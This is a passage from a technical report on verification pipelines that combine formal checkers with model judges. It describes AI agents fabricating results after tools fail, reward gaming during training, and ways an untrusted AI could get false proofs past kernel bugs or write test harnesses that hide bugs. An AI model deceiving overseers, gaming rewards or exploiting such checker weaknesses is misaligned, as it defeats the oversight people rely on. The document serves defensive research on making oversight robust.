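| Compiler, runtime and libraries | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Checker and its supporting tools | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The table omits a handful of crashes in CompCert because Yang and colleagues do not give their location. It splits the eleven shim-layer bugs because two arose in the software underneath. In one of these, a function generated from Verdi's verified code ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was right, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

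A formal description can contain a mistake while the proof that should expose it goes unchecked, as a dispute over libcrux, a cryptography library, illustrates. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, reports that the library's formal description of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, contained a mistake dating from August 2024. An attempt to prove that the code matched the description should have exposed it, but the project had configured the prover to assume that proof instead of checking it. The project's status page still listed the component as verified. This is one party's account, and Symbolic Software notes that Cryspen, which makes libcrux, has published a reply.

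Faults in the compiler, runtime or libraries are harder to notice, because the source code and its proof can both be right. Donaldson gives the example of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If Dafny's compiler generates the wrong code, the proof about the source still holds, but the program that runs is not the one that was proved correct. Reviewing the source would not reveal the fault.

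Such faults can also affect the checking of proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem. The cause was a fault in a low-level function for handling text, not in the kernel's rules. The security firm found it while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the next version fixed it.

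### Bugs in the checker itself

A kernel bug is potentially the most serious, because it can affect any theorem. If a kernel accepts a proof of "False", the statement that is never true, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement, since every statement follows from a false one. Lean's developers fixed two bugs of this kind in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel. An attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat. Lean recommends checking proofs that may be dishonest with a separate tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

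The other bug did affect comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready one hour later, according to Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the repaired version the same day.

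The two discoveries prompted a wider clean-up. The notes for Lean's 10 August release list five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected comparator users. Lean's 21 August patch closed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three.

One defence is to check each proof with a second kernel written by someone else. Lean's slides from June 2026 name several, including nanoda and lean4lean, and argue that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The bugs of that summer put the idea to the test, with mixed results:

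| Bug | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar's, fixed in July | Did not have the bug, but a week-old version accepted the false proof because of an unrelated one | Had the same bug, because it had copied the design of that part |
| Selsam's, in how the kernel stored earlier comparisons | Rejected both known false proofs | Not reported |
| Selsam's, in how the kernel recognised propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
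| Selsam's, in Lean's runtime | Not affected | Not reported |

An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have stopped three of the four. That is useful, but much less than one would expect if the two kernels' errors were independent. When Yang and colleagues tested compilers, they never saw two unrelated ones produce the same wrong output. But their test programs were random, whereas a person or model trying to get a false proof accepted can look for a weakness that two kernels share, or combine a separate weakness in each. Kumar thinks the overlap with nanoda's bug was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report of it.

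How much kernel bugs matter depends on who supplies the proof. Donaldson describes how fuzzing has found faults in several verification tools, including fifty in Frama-C, which analyses C programs, but is "not fully sold" on the danger they pose. That doubt is reasonable for honest users, who would have to trigger a rare fault by accident, and the fault would have to hide a real mistake in their work. According to Lean's September notes, Selsam's three routes also require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source. An oversight pipeline has to treat the AI system it oversees as an untrusted source.

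Lean's developers and users have since made these faults harder to reintroduce. Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite for kernels. Its results page *Checker "sonanoda"* shows that in June the suite had 49 tests that a kernel must reject, and by late November it had 97. According to the suite's *Checker "official"* page, Lean's own kernel rejected all 97 and accepted all 150 tests that it should accept, including Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which took 34 minutes to check. These tests guard mainly against known kinds of fault, so a perfect score does not rule out new ones.

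### Results that the kernel never checked

Even a perfect kernel gives no assurance if the surrounding software accepts a proof that the kernel has not checked. Until version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's front end, which prepares proofs for the kernel, could make a proof attempt look successful although no theorem had passed the normal check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three published results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, depended on this bug. One was on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, both collections of competition problems. Three results hardly change the model's overall score, but anyone who read them as machine-checked proofs received false assurance.

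IronFleet's build tool similarly reported success after a crash, and the clinical-rules program reported timeouts as "safe". In each case, software treated the absence of an error as a pass. A pipeline can avoid this by accepting a result only when the kernel confirms the theorem by name. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also advise evaluators to list the axioms behind each proof, because a proof can rest on an unproved assumption. They recommend restricting a Lean feature that accepts a compiled program's output in place of a proof, since using it means trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

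An audit covered five benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine could confirm the fault, such as a statement that is impossible to prove or trivially true. Many of these are wrong formalisations, which can raise or lower scores. Two models solved none of 20 faulty problems as originally stated, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were easier than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the models' scores.

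### Routing by component

In the three software tests, nobody found proved code that violated its proved property. The kernel bugs show that a false proof can pass the checker, but the known examples exploited specific faults that developers could repair. Pipeline designers therefore have good reason to trust a proof for what it covers, but no reason to extend that trust to the rest of the program.

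For the clinic, this means routing parts of the calendar program separately. The proof may cover the function that books appointments but not the code that imports them from another clinic's files. The import code belongs in the fallback region, even though it is part of the same "verified" program. It also deserves more testing than its size suggests. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at those components detected 13 of the 16.

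To find gaps in a specification, developers can use a different test, in which they damage the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. If the clinic deletes the step that saves a confirmed appointment and the checker still approves the program, nothing in the specification requires appointments to be saved. Fonseca and colleagues automated this test for IronFleet with random edits. Their tool rediscovered the missing exactly-once requirement after an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third, so it helps if a developer can suggest where to look.

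The remaining gaps are mostly a matter of record-keeping. The pipeline should store, with each "accepted" verdict, the exact theorem, the functions it covers, any proofs or axioms it assumes, and the versions of the kernel, compiler and runtime. Then, when someone reports a bug like those of July 2026, the clinic can find the affected proofs and recheck them with a repaired kernel.

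## Choosing the order in which checker and judge are used

A designer who knows what a checker can settle and what its verdicts cover must still decide when the model judge reviews each case. Five arrangements are common, and each misses a different kind of error.

| Arrangement | What happens to a case | Error that gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker first | The checker settles what it can, and the judge decides the rest | The judge's mistakes on the rest | A judge call for every case the checker leaves |
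| Judge first | The judge decides when it is confident, and the checker gets the doubtful cases | Confident mistakes, which never reach the checker | A judge call for every case, and some checker runs |
| Checker's output as evidence | The judge reads the tool's result and then decides | A tool result that the judge misreads or wrongly trusts | Both stages, one after the other |
| Model prepares the input | A model translates the case, and the tool decides | A correct answer to the wrong question | One or more translations per case |
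| Small questions | Models answer factual questions, and fixed logic combines the answers | A wrong fact or a missing rule | A model call for most questions |

### The checker first, then the judge

In a cascade, one checker runs first and only the cases it does not settle go to the next. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a physics benchmark, marks answers this way. A rule-based matcher first compares a model's final answer with the reference answer, using different rules for different types of answer, such as numbers, equations and short phrases. Answers that don't match go to a judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which decides whether they are equivalent to the reference answer.

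Chen and colleagues report how many answers each stage accepted when a small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each of 280 olympiad questions 24 times, giving 6,720 answers. The rules accepted 739. The judge accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, typically ones in which the model had rearranged an equation, used another symbol for a constant or rounded a number differently. The judge therefore made about 70% of the 2,492 acceptances.

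The precision of the whole cascade is an average of the two stages' precision, weighted by the acceptances each contributes:

overall precision = (checker's acceptances × checker's precision + judge's acceptances × judge's precision) ÷ all acceptances

Chen and colleagues did not measure the judge's precision. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 79% of its acceptances were right and that the rules made no mistakes:

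(739 × 1 + 1,753 × 0.79) ÷ 2,492 = 85%

About 15% of all acceptances would then be wrong, even with a perfect first stage. The precision of the rules matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 96% would raise the share of wrong acceptances by only about one percentage point.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because StudyBench counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts passes. In this example, the judge would accept about 8% of wrong answers, assuming it rejected no right ones. If its mistakes were independent, a model that got a question wrong eight times would have almost an even chance of being counted as having solved it. The mistakes probably aren't independent, so the real effect would be smaller.

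Chen and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that the judge would accept all 739 cases the rules accepted. They report 100% precision and 30% recall for the rules, but the precision follows from that assumption, and the recall treats every acceptance by the judge as correct. They were more careful about training. When a model is trained on StudyBench's marks, only the rules supply the reward, because using the judge could lead to reward gaming, where a model earns its grader's approval without doing the task well.

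### Using a learned score without letting it overrule the rules

Keeping the judge out of training is prudent, but the model then gets no credit for right answers in an unusual form. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called HERO, which combines a rule-based matcher with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The matcher tends to reject some right answers, while the reward model tends to accept wrong ones. On 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to mark automatically, the best matcher had a precision of 100% and a recall of 68%. The reward model, with a low acceptance threshold, had a precision of 68% and a recall of 92%.

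Training has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If the matcher rejects every attempt, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. HERO therefore groups the attempts by the matcher's verdict and rescales the reward model's scores within each group. In the setting for easily checked problems, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer can never outscore an accepted answer to the same problem, however high the reward model's original score for it.

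Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on easily checked problems and tested it on two sets of problems whose answers are hard to check. It averaged 66.3% when trained with HERO, 57.1% with the matcher alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. GPT-4o marked these tests, so the scores depend on a judge. On one of the test sets, training with a weighted sum of the two signals reached 61.4% at best, against 73.2% for HERO.

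The reward model did worst when used without a matcher. In one run on hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 training steps, while accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% to almost zero. HERO limits this kind of reward gaming but cannot rule it out, because when the matcher rejects every attempt at a problem, the reward model alone determines which attempts the training reinforces.

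### The judge first, then the checker

If the checker is slow or uses a lot of computation, it makes sense to run the judge first and send the checker only the cases where the judge's verdict has low confidence. A software verifier may need minutes of processor time, while a model judge usually returns a verdict in seconds.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this order in detail, although its second step is a stronger judge and not a formal tool. JEV, the cheap first judge, returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. If the probability is at least 0.9, JEV's verdict is used, and otherwise GPT-6's is. The test had 1,610 pairs of answers, and the task was to pick the better answer in each pair. JEV sent 31.5% of the pairs on to GPT-6. Together the two judges were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. They could be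 more accurate than GPT-6 alone because they made different mistakes.

A sound checker used second would not catch JEV's confident mistakes, because confident verdicts never reach it. With a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was. On open-ended text with no reference to compare it with, JEV and two other judges did little better than chance, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%.

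The threshold also needs testing on local data. When GPT-5.6 was the second model, a threshold chosen on 96 pairs left the cascade 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone on a set of difficult pairs. Li and colleagues then tried a stricter rule on two new sets. Using 100 labelled pairs from each, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the loss of accuracy within two points, even on a pessimistic estimate. On 570 further pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of them to the second model and saved only a quarter of the fee.

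### Judges that abstain

In some cases, even the last judge in a cascade has low confidence in its verdict. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi accept a judge's verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold. They set the thresholds so that, with high probability, the accepted verdicts agree with human ones at a chosen rate.

Guarantees of this kind come from tests on cases with known answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) count the wrong verdicts among those that pass the threshold and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, if a designer fixes a threshold in advance and 59 accepted verdicts contain no errors, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one weakens this guarantee unless the designer corrects for the search.

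Later papers have found weaknesses in the *Trust or Escalate* method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested using GPT-4's confidence without adjusting it, with a target of 85% agreement with people. On two of four datasets, every run missed the target. A separately trained estimate of confidence met it more often. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that the guarantees become unreliable when a judge chooses among many answers, because higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people. It proposes first making a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then having the judge choose from it or abstain.

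Even a valid guarantee holds only on average across accepted verdicts, and only while new cases resemble those in the trial. A strict target can also mean that the judge decides few cases. When Badshah and colleagues allowed at most 5% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, no judge decided more than 21% of the cases in any test, and in most tests the judges decided almost none. In the main tests, another small model supplied the "known" answers by comparing each answer with a stored one, so the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of that comparison.

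### The checker's output as evidence

When a judge is unsure whether an answer is right, Badshah and colleagues have a program search the web. The judge reads the top three results and decides again, abstaining only if it is still unsure. On a set of factual questions, with a 20% limit on errors, this raised the share of cases that one judge could decide from 7% to 82%. But in 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain.

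An analyser's warning or a test result can serve as evidence in the same way. The judge makes the final decision, so it can set aside a false alarm, but it can also dismiss a real one or accept a wrong result. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and ran Python scripts to help it judge whether AI agents had behaved properly. Across seven agents and three benchmarks, the scripts raised accuracy in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the average gain over all 21 was about 6 points. In one of the two exceptions, accuracy fell from 72% to 59%.

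### A model prepares the input, and the tool decides

In this arrangement the model only translates, and the tool's verdict is final. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks work this way. An answer's persuasiveness has no effect on the solver, so the main risk is a bad translation.

Handing the final decision to code does not always improve accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two ways of marking 150 multiple-choice replies. In one, a model read the reply and the reference answer and decided whether they matched. In the other, the model only extracted the chosen option, without seeing the reference, and a program made the comparison. JEV agreed with the existing labels on 91.3% of replies when it made the comparison itself and on 86.0% when it only extracted the option. GPT-4.1 mini scored 87.3% both ways. The sample is too small to show that extraction is worse, but neither model scored higher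 with it.

### Small questions, combined by logic

A pipeline can ask a model a series of small factual questions and use fixed logic to reach the conclusion, instead of asking the model for a verdict or a full translation. FormalJudge, which Zhou and colleagues propose, reviews an AI agent's actions this way.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge reviews the bookings in four steps:

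1. A model breaks the request into small questions. Is there a flight? What is the total cost? When does the flight arrive, and when does the hotel stay begin?
2. A program reads prices, dates and other structured data directly from the agent's records. A model answers the remaining questions and sees only the part of the record that each one concerns.
3. A model writes the rules in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. The total must be no more than $800, and if there is a flight, the check-in date must be no earlier than the arrival date.
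4. The solver Z3 tests the facts against the rules. The total of $750 is within the budget, but 15 March is earlier than 16 March, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The verdict is right, but the date rule doesn't quite match what the user asked for, and the solver cannot detect the mismatch. The rule would also accept a hotel stay that began on 17 March and left the user without a room on the first night.

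To detect deception, FormalJudge uses 15 yes-or-no questions and a few fixed rules. One rule reports deception if the agent's tools failed, the agent gave a substantive answer anyway, and it did not mention the failure. In one test an agent could not open a briefing on media ethics but wrote a confident policy memo about it. A plain model judge and one that reasoned step by step both rated the agent honest. FormalJudge reported deception because the rule does not depend on the quality of the memo.

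Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6% over model judges. The size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark, as these average accuracies across the seven agents show:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Plain judge | Judge with Python scripts | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Harmful actions, such as clicking a scam link | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | Users' constraints on travel, shopping and food orders | 66% | 70% | 75% |
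| Deceivers | Made-up results after a tool fails | 65% | 75% | 94% |

These figures mostly measure agreement with other models. For the main comparison, three frontier models voted on whether each agent had behaved properly, and one of them was Claude Opus 4.5, which FormalJudge itself used. The large gain on Deceivers needs particular caution because the benchmark and FormalJudge use almost exactly the same rule for deception. Zhou and colleagues broke the agents' tools in some of the benchmark's runs, and they expected such a run to be deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without admitting the problem.

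Formal proof also probably contributes less to the gain than well-chosen questions and explicit rules do. Zhou and colleagues argue that a Python script checks only particular cases, while Dafny can prove that a property holds for every input. But a review of one finished booking involves only one case, and once the facts are fixed, ordinary code can compare $750 with $800 as reliably as a solver.

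That would still be a useful result, especially for small judges. In a separate test on deception, FormalJudge kept its accuracy above 90% even when a judge with 7 billion parameters reviewed an agent with 72 billion. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the models, which leave out a requirement or get a fact wrong. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three facts in the deception rule right only 86% of the time.

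*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines the answers in ordinary Python instead of using the solver. Under one of its policies, a customer-service agent must escalate when a customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. A small model can judge whether two messages raise the same problem, and code can count how many times it was raised. A strong model drafts the code and the questions for the small model, looks for cases where they depart from the written policy, and revises them.

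When GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, answered the questions, accuracy on three policy tasks rose from 56–60% to 82–87%. On a fourth task, the programs also made verdicts steadier. Over five runs, two open models using SCOPE's programs changed their verdict at least once on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both judged the cases directly. But a program that omits an exception in the policy will make the same mistake every time, and Mazza and Levi note that only a strong model, not a formal verifier, checks the program against the policy.

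### Cost and delay

The average cost of a cascade is the cost of its first stage plus the cost of its second stage times the share of cases that reach it. StudyBench's rules cost almost nothing to run, but they save little because 89% of answers still go to the judge. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 verdicts and typically answers in 0.15 seconds, compared with about $12 and 1.9 seconds for GPT-6. The cascade sent 31.5% of pairs to GPT-6 but cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone, mainly because many of those pairs came from a benchmark that is more expensive to judge. On the two new sets, where most pairs went to both judges, the typical delay was almost the same as for GPT-6 alone.

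Gathering evidence only for doubtful cases saves money if the judge can settle enough cases without it. In one test, Badshah and colleagues' largest judge settled 45% of trivia questions without a web search, and their smallest settled 9%. When a model translates the input for a formal solver, the translation usually takes longer than the solving. Z3 needed only milliseconds to solve each small set of clinical rules.

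Asking a model judge many small questions can be the slowest arrangement. For each case of possible deception, FormalJudge asks up to 15 questions, with a limit of 30 seconds for each and 180 seconds for Dafny. That is acceptable for a review after the fact, but often too slow for approving an action while a user waits. SCOPE does much of the work at the start, when a frontier model spends up to eight rounds building a program that cheap models then run.

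The clinic should run its solver first, on every booking, because each check takes only milliseconds. Running the judge first is better suited to tools that take minutes, and only where a confident mistake by the judge would do little harm. A write outside an array could do a lot of harm, so the clinic should run the slow verifier on every new version of its program, whatever the judge's verdict.

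## Who should dismiss a static analyser's warning

Each time the clinic runs a verifier on a new version of its program, it will get a list of warnings, most of them probably false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a research tool called Suture raised 251 warnings about the drivers in one version of the Android kernel, and only 24 pointed to real bugs. A driver is the code that operates a device such as a sound card. The kernel here is the core of an operating system, not a proof kernel. Reviewing every warning takes a lot of time, so several teams have tried using a model judge to throw out the false ones.

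### Why dismissing is harder than confirming

A reviewer can confirm a bug by finding one run of the program in which the error happens. Dismissing the warning is correct only if no run can produce the error, and clean test runs cannot establish that.

If a model wrongly keeps a warning, a person wastes a few minutes on it, but wrongly dismissing one gives the clinic false assurance. Nobody looks at a dismissed warning again, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails.

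### The Tencent study

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, scans every code change with its own static analyser. A developer reviews each warning, and a second reviewer checks any that the developer thinks are false. Each review takes about ten minutes. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 433 of these warnings from the company's advertising software, covering three common errors: dividing by zero, accessing memory outside an array, and following a pointer that leads nowhere. Tencent's reviewers had judged 105 of the warnings real and 328 false. The study left out many false alarms that had incomplete records, so its share of false alarms is lower than the usual rate of over 90%.

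Directly asking a model whether a warning was real worked badly. GPT-4o, for example, removed 45% of the false alarms but also dismissed 34% of the real bugs. The best technique, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along the path to the error. Model agents then judge whether the program can ever follow that path. LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also dismissed real bugs. The numbers of lost bugs below are calculated from the study's rounded recall figures.

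| Model used in LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | about 26 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | about 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | about 13 |

The models that removed the most false alarms also dismissed the most real bugs. GPT-4o removed about 13 more false alarms than Claude Opus 4 but missed about 13 more real bugs, which would leave almost any team worse off. All four models are out of date, so the exact rates matter less than this pattern. Du and colleagues acknowledge that recall fell short of the 90% that companies expect, and conclude that people still need to do some of the reviewing. They think the technique could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review. The models' explanations also cut the time for a human review from about ten minutes to three, and a team could get that benefit without letting the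 model dismiss any warnings.

The study also shows why accuracy is a bad way to score this task. LineVul, an older classifier, dismissed every warning and so found no bugs, but its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the warnings were false.

Li, Pei and colleagues built a system called BugLens that guides the model more closely. The model first considers what harm could follow if an attacker could set the suspect value to anything, ignoring every safety check in the code. If it finds none, BugLens drops the warning. Otherwise the model works out which checks the value has to pass and whether any input can get around them. On 120 warnings that included 22 real bugs, BugLens missed none of the bugs with o3-mini, but missed between 1 and 13 with five other models.

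Of the 24 real bugs that Suture found, BugLens also kept four that earlier human reviewers had dismissed, so human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. The labels in the Tencent study came from human reviewers, so any bug that both reviewers missed would count as a false alarm.

### A safety check that misled a model and a reviewer

One bug in an Android sound driver got past both a model-based filter and a human reviewer. The driver has an array with 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15, and it receives a count from a user's program. It rejects any count above 16, then copies the count into a variable n and writes to slots 1 through n − 1. If n is at most 16, no write goes past slot 15, so someone who reads only these lines will probably conclude that the analyser's warning is false.

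The bug arises because the count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, while n has only 32 bits. A negative count passes the check because it is less than 16. When the driver copies the count into n, it keeps only the last 32 bits, which is the same as adding or subtracting 2³² until the number fits. A count of −(2³² − 17) therefore becomes 17, and the driver writes to slot 16, outside the array. The vendor has since fixed the bug.

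A precise analyser would catch this, because it would track every value the count can take, but analysing a whole kernel that precisely is impractical. Analysing only the few lines around the write is quick. However, the analyser then lacks the objects and settings that the rest of the kernel would have set up, so it may raise a false alarm.

### How EVIDENT divides the work

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, propose a system called EVIDENT, in which a model supplies the missing context and a formal tool makes the decision. The tool is Eva, the abstract interpreter in Frama-C, and the verdict to rely on is that an error cannot occur in the program it analysed. EVIDENT handles a warning in five steps:

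1. It takes four facts from the original warning: the untrusted input, the line where the error might happen, the route the input takes to that line, and the chain of function calls along the way. The model cannot change these.
2. The model writes a short C program called a harness. The harness creates the objects that the driver expects and then calls the driver's real code. The model can look up definitions in the kernel's source while it works.
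3. The harness must let every numeric input take any value that its type allows. The model decides where an input enters, but not its range.
4. EVIDENT compiles the harness and runs three checks on it. If one fails, the model sees the reason and can try again a limited number of times.
5. Eva analyses the harness, first quickly and then, if time allows, more precisely.

EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness passes every check and Eva rules out the error. If Eva cannot rule it out, runs out of time or never gets an acceptable harness, the warning stays on the list for a person to review.

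The checks are necessary because the model writes part of the program that Eva examines. Unlike a bad proof, which a proof kernel rejects, a bad harness can pass Eva's analysis. In the sound driver, a model might assume that a sensible count lies between 0 and 16 and write that range into the harness. Eva would then correctly find no error, but only because the harness excluded the negative counts that cause it.

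Each check looks for a different way in which a harness can hide a bug:

- **Has the harness narrowed an input?** One model gave an index its full range, as required, but then added its own test that stopped the harness whenever the index was too large. EVIDENT compares the range at the start with the range just before the driver's code begins, and rejects the harness if any values have gone missing.
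- **Does the analysis reach the suspect line?** Another harness built an object with the wrong layout. Eva stopped at an invalid memory access before it reached the line in question, so it raised no alarm there.
- **Does the analysis follow the reported route?** A third harness left out a function that the driver was supposed to call. The driver used a fallback instead, and reached the suspect line without running part of the code that the warning was about.

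### Results on 200 warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the whole kernel source and could abstain. In both, the model makes the final decision. A second version of Codex was also told to prioritise not losing real bugs. All the systems in this table used GPT-5.5, and the last row is simple arithmetic.

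| System | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs lost, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to be cautious | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Dismissing every warning | 160 | 40 | 80.0% |

EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table, and the useless policy of dismissing everything has the highest. Accuracy weights a lost bug and a needless review equally, so it is the wrong measure for a team that cares much more about lost bugs. Telling Codex to be cautious saved seven bugs and added only one false alarm, though Codex still lost more than a quarter of the bugs. Any team that lets a model decide should include such an instruction.

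For the comparison, Li and colleagues switched off BugLens's assessment of harm, because their labels record only whether the reported error can happen. Some of the 40 bugs may therefore be of little use to an attacker, and losing them would matter less than it appears from the table.

With weaker models, EVIDENT removed fewer false alarms but still lost no bugs. It removed 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. These models more often failed to produce an acceptable harness, and EVIDENT then kept the warning. BugLens lost 14, 17 and 4 bugs with the same three models, though with GPT-5.4 mini it removed only 28 false alarms.

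One false alarm shows how a weak model can do better when it doesn't have to decide whether to dismiss the warning. A driver checked that a count was within a limit, then copied that many values into two arrays. In BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini identified the need to compare the limit with the size of the arrays, but it never looked up the two figures, which were both 18, and it kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model wrote a working harness, the compiler filled in the figures, and Eva showed that the writes were safe.

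Li and colleagues also examined the 58 false alarms that EVIDENT kept with GPT-5.5. In 22 of them, the code that Eva analysed included the relevant safety checks, but Eva could not prove that they were sufficient. In 21, a simplified stand-in for a kernel function left out a limit that the real function enforces. In nine, the harness started too late in the chain of calls and skipped a check that an earlier function would have made. Better harnesses and stand-ins could therefore remove more false alarms without giving the model any more authority. EVIDENT costs about $0.50 per attempt, against $1.20 for Codex, but it takes about ten minutes per warning, mostly for Eva's analysis.

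### Which restrictions on the model matter

To find out which parts of the design protect the bugs, Li and colleagues ran four variants on the same warnings, all with GPT-5.5:

| Input values | Checks on the harness | Final decision | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | No | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Full range | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full range | Yes | GPT-5.5, after seeing Eva's result | 98 | 4 |
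| Full range | Yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

Most of the protection comes from the rule that inputs must take their full range. Without it, the model chose ranges that seemed plausible, and in eight of the nine lost bugs the range was too narrow to include the values that trigger the error. Some of the 116 false alarms also disappeared because the ranges were too narrow. The checks saved only one more bug, a difference too small to mean much statistically. But they detected the fault that had hidden that bug, and when Li and colleagues applied them to the unchecked harnesses, EVIDENT kept all 40.

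GPT-5.5 did worse than Eva alone when it made the final decision on Eva's findings. It had the harness, Eva's output and the kernel source, and it could overrule Eva in either direction. It removed four fewer false alarms than Eva alone and dismissed four real bugs that Eva had kept. In three of those cases, it made a mistake about how C handles integers, as the earlier reviewers of the sound driver had. In the fourth, it judged the operation safe and discounted Eva's alarm. The four missed bugs could be bad luck, but letting the model decide brought no benefit to offset them.

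### What no losses in 40 can show

The three checks look for mistakes that Li and colleagues had seen models make, so they do not prove that every bug in the driver will also appear in the harness. They would miss, for instance, a harness that let each of two inputs take any value but forced the two to be equal. Errors in Frama-C or in the stand-ins for kernel functions could also hide a bug, so both belong to the trusted base. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models tend to accept a tool's false assurances, so a wrong dismissal might be hard to catch later.

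Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to write a good harness, and they leave deliberate evasion out of their study. Designers of an oversight pipeline cannot assume this of the AI system it oversees, so at the very least, the system that wrote the program should not also write the harness.

Small set-up programs can hide bugs even when researchers develop them systematically. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) tested 73 such programs on four operating systems for embedded devices, using a different kind of tool that follows loops for a limited number of steps. The programs exposed 74% of the known bugs the researchers had recreated, and another 9% when the tool followed more steps, but the remaining 17% stayed hidden. This result is a reason to doubt that EVIDENT's true loss rate is zero, although EVIDENT's restrictions on inputs may make it safer.

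The test itself cannot rule out a loss rate of several percent. Suppose that EVIDENT loses a fraction p of real bugs in the long run, and that each bug is independent of the others. The chance that it loses none of 40 is then (1 − p)⁴⁰. If p were 2%, this would happen 45% of the time, so a clean result would be no surprise. The chance drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

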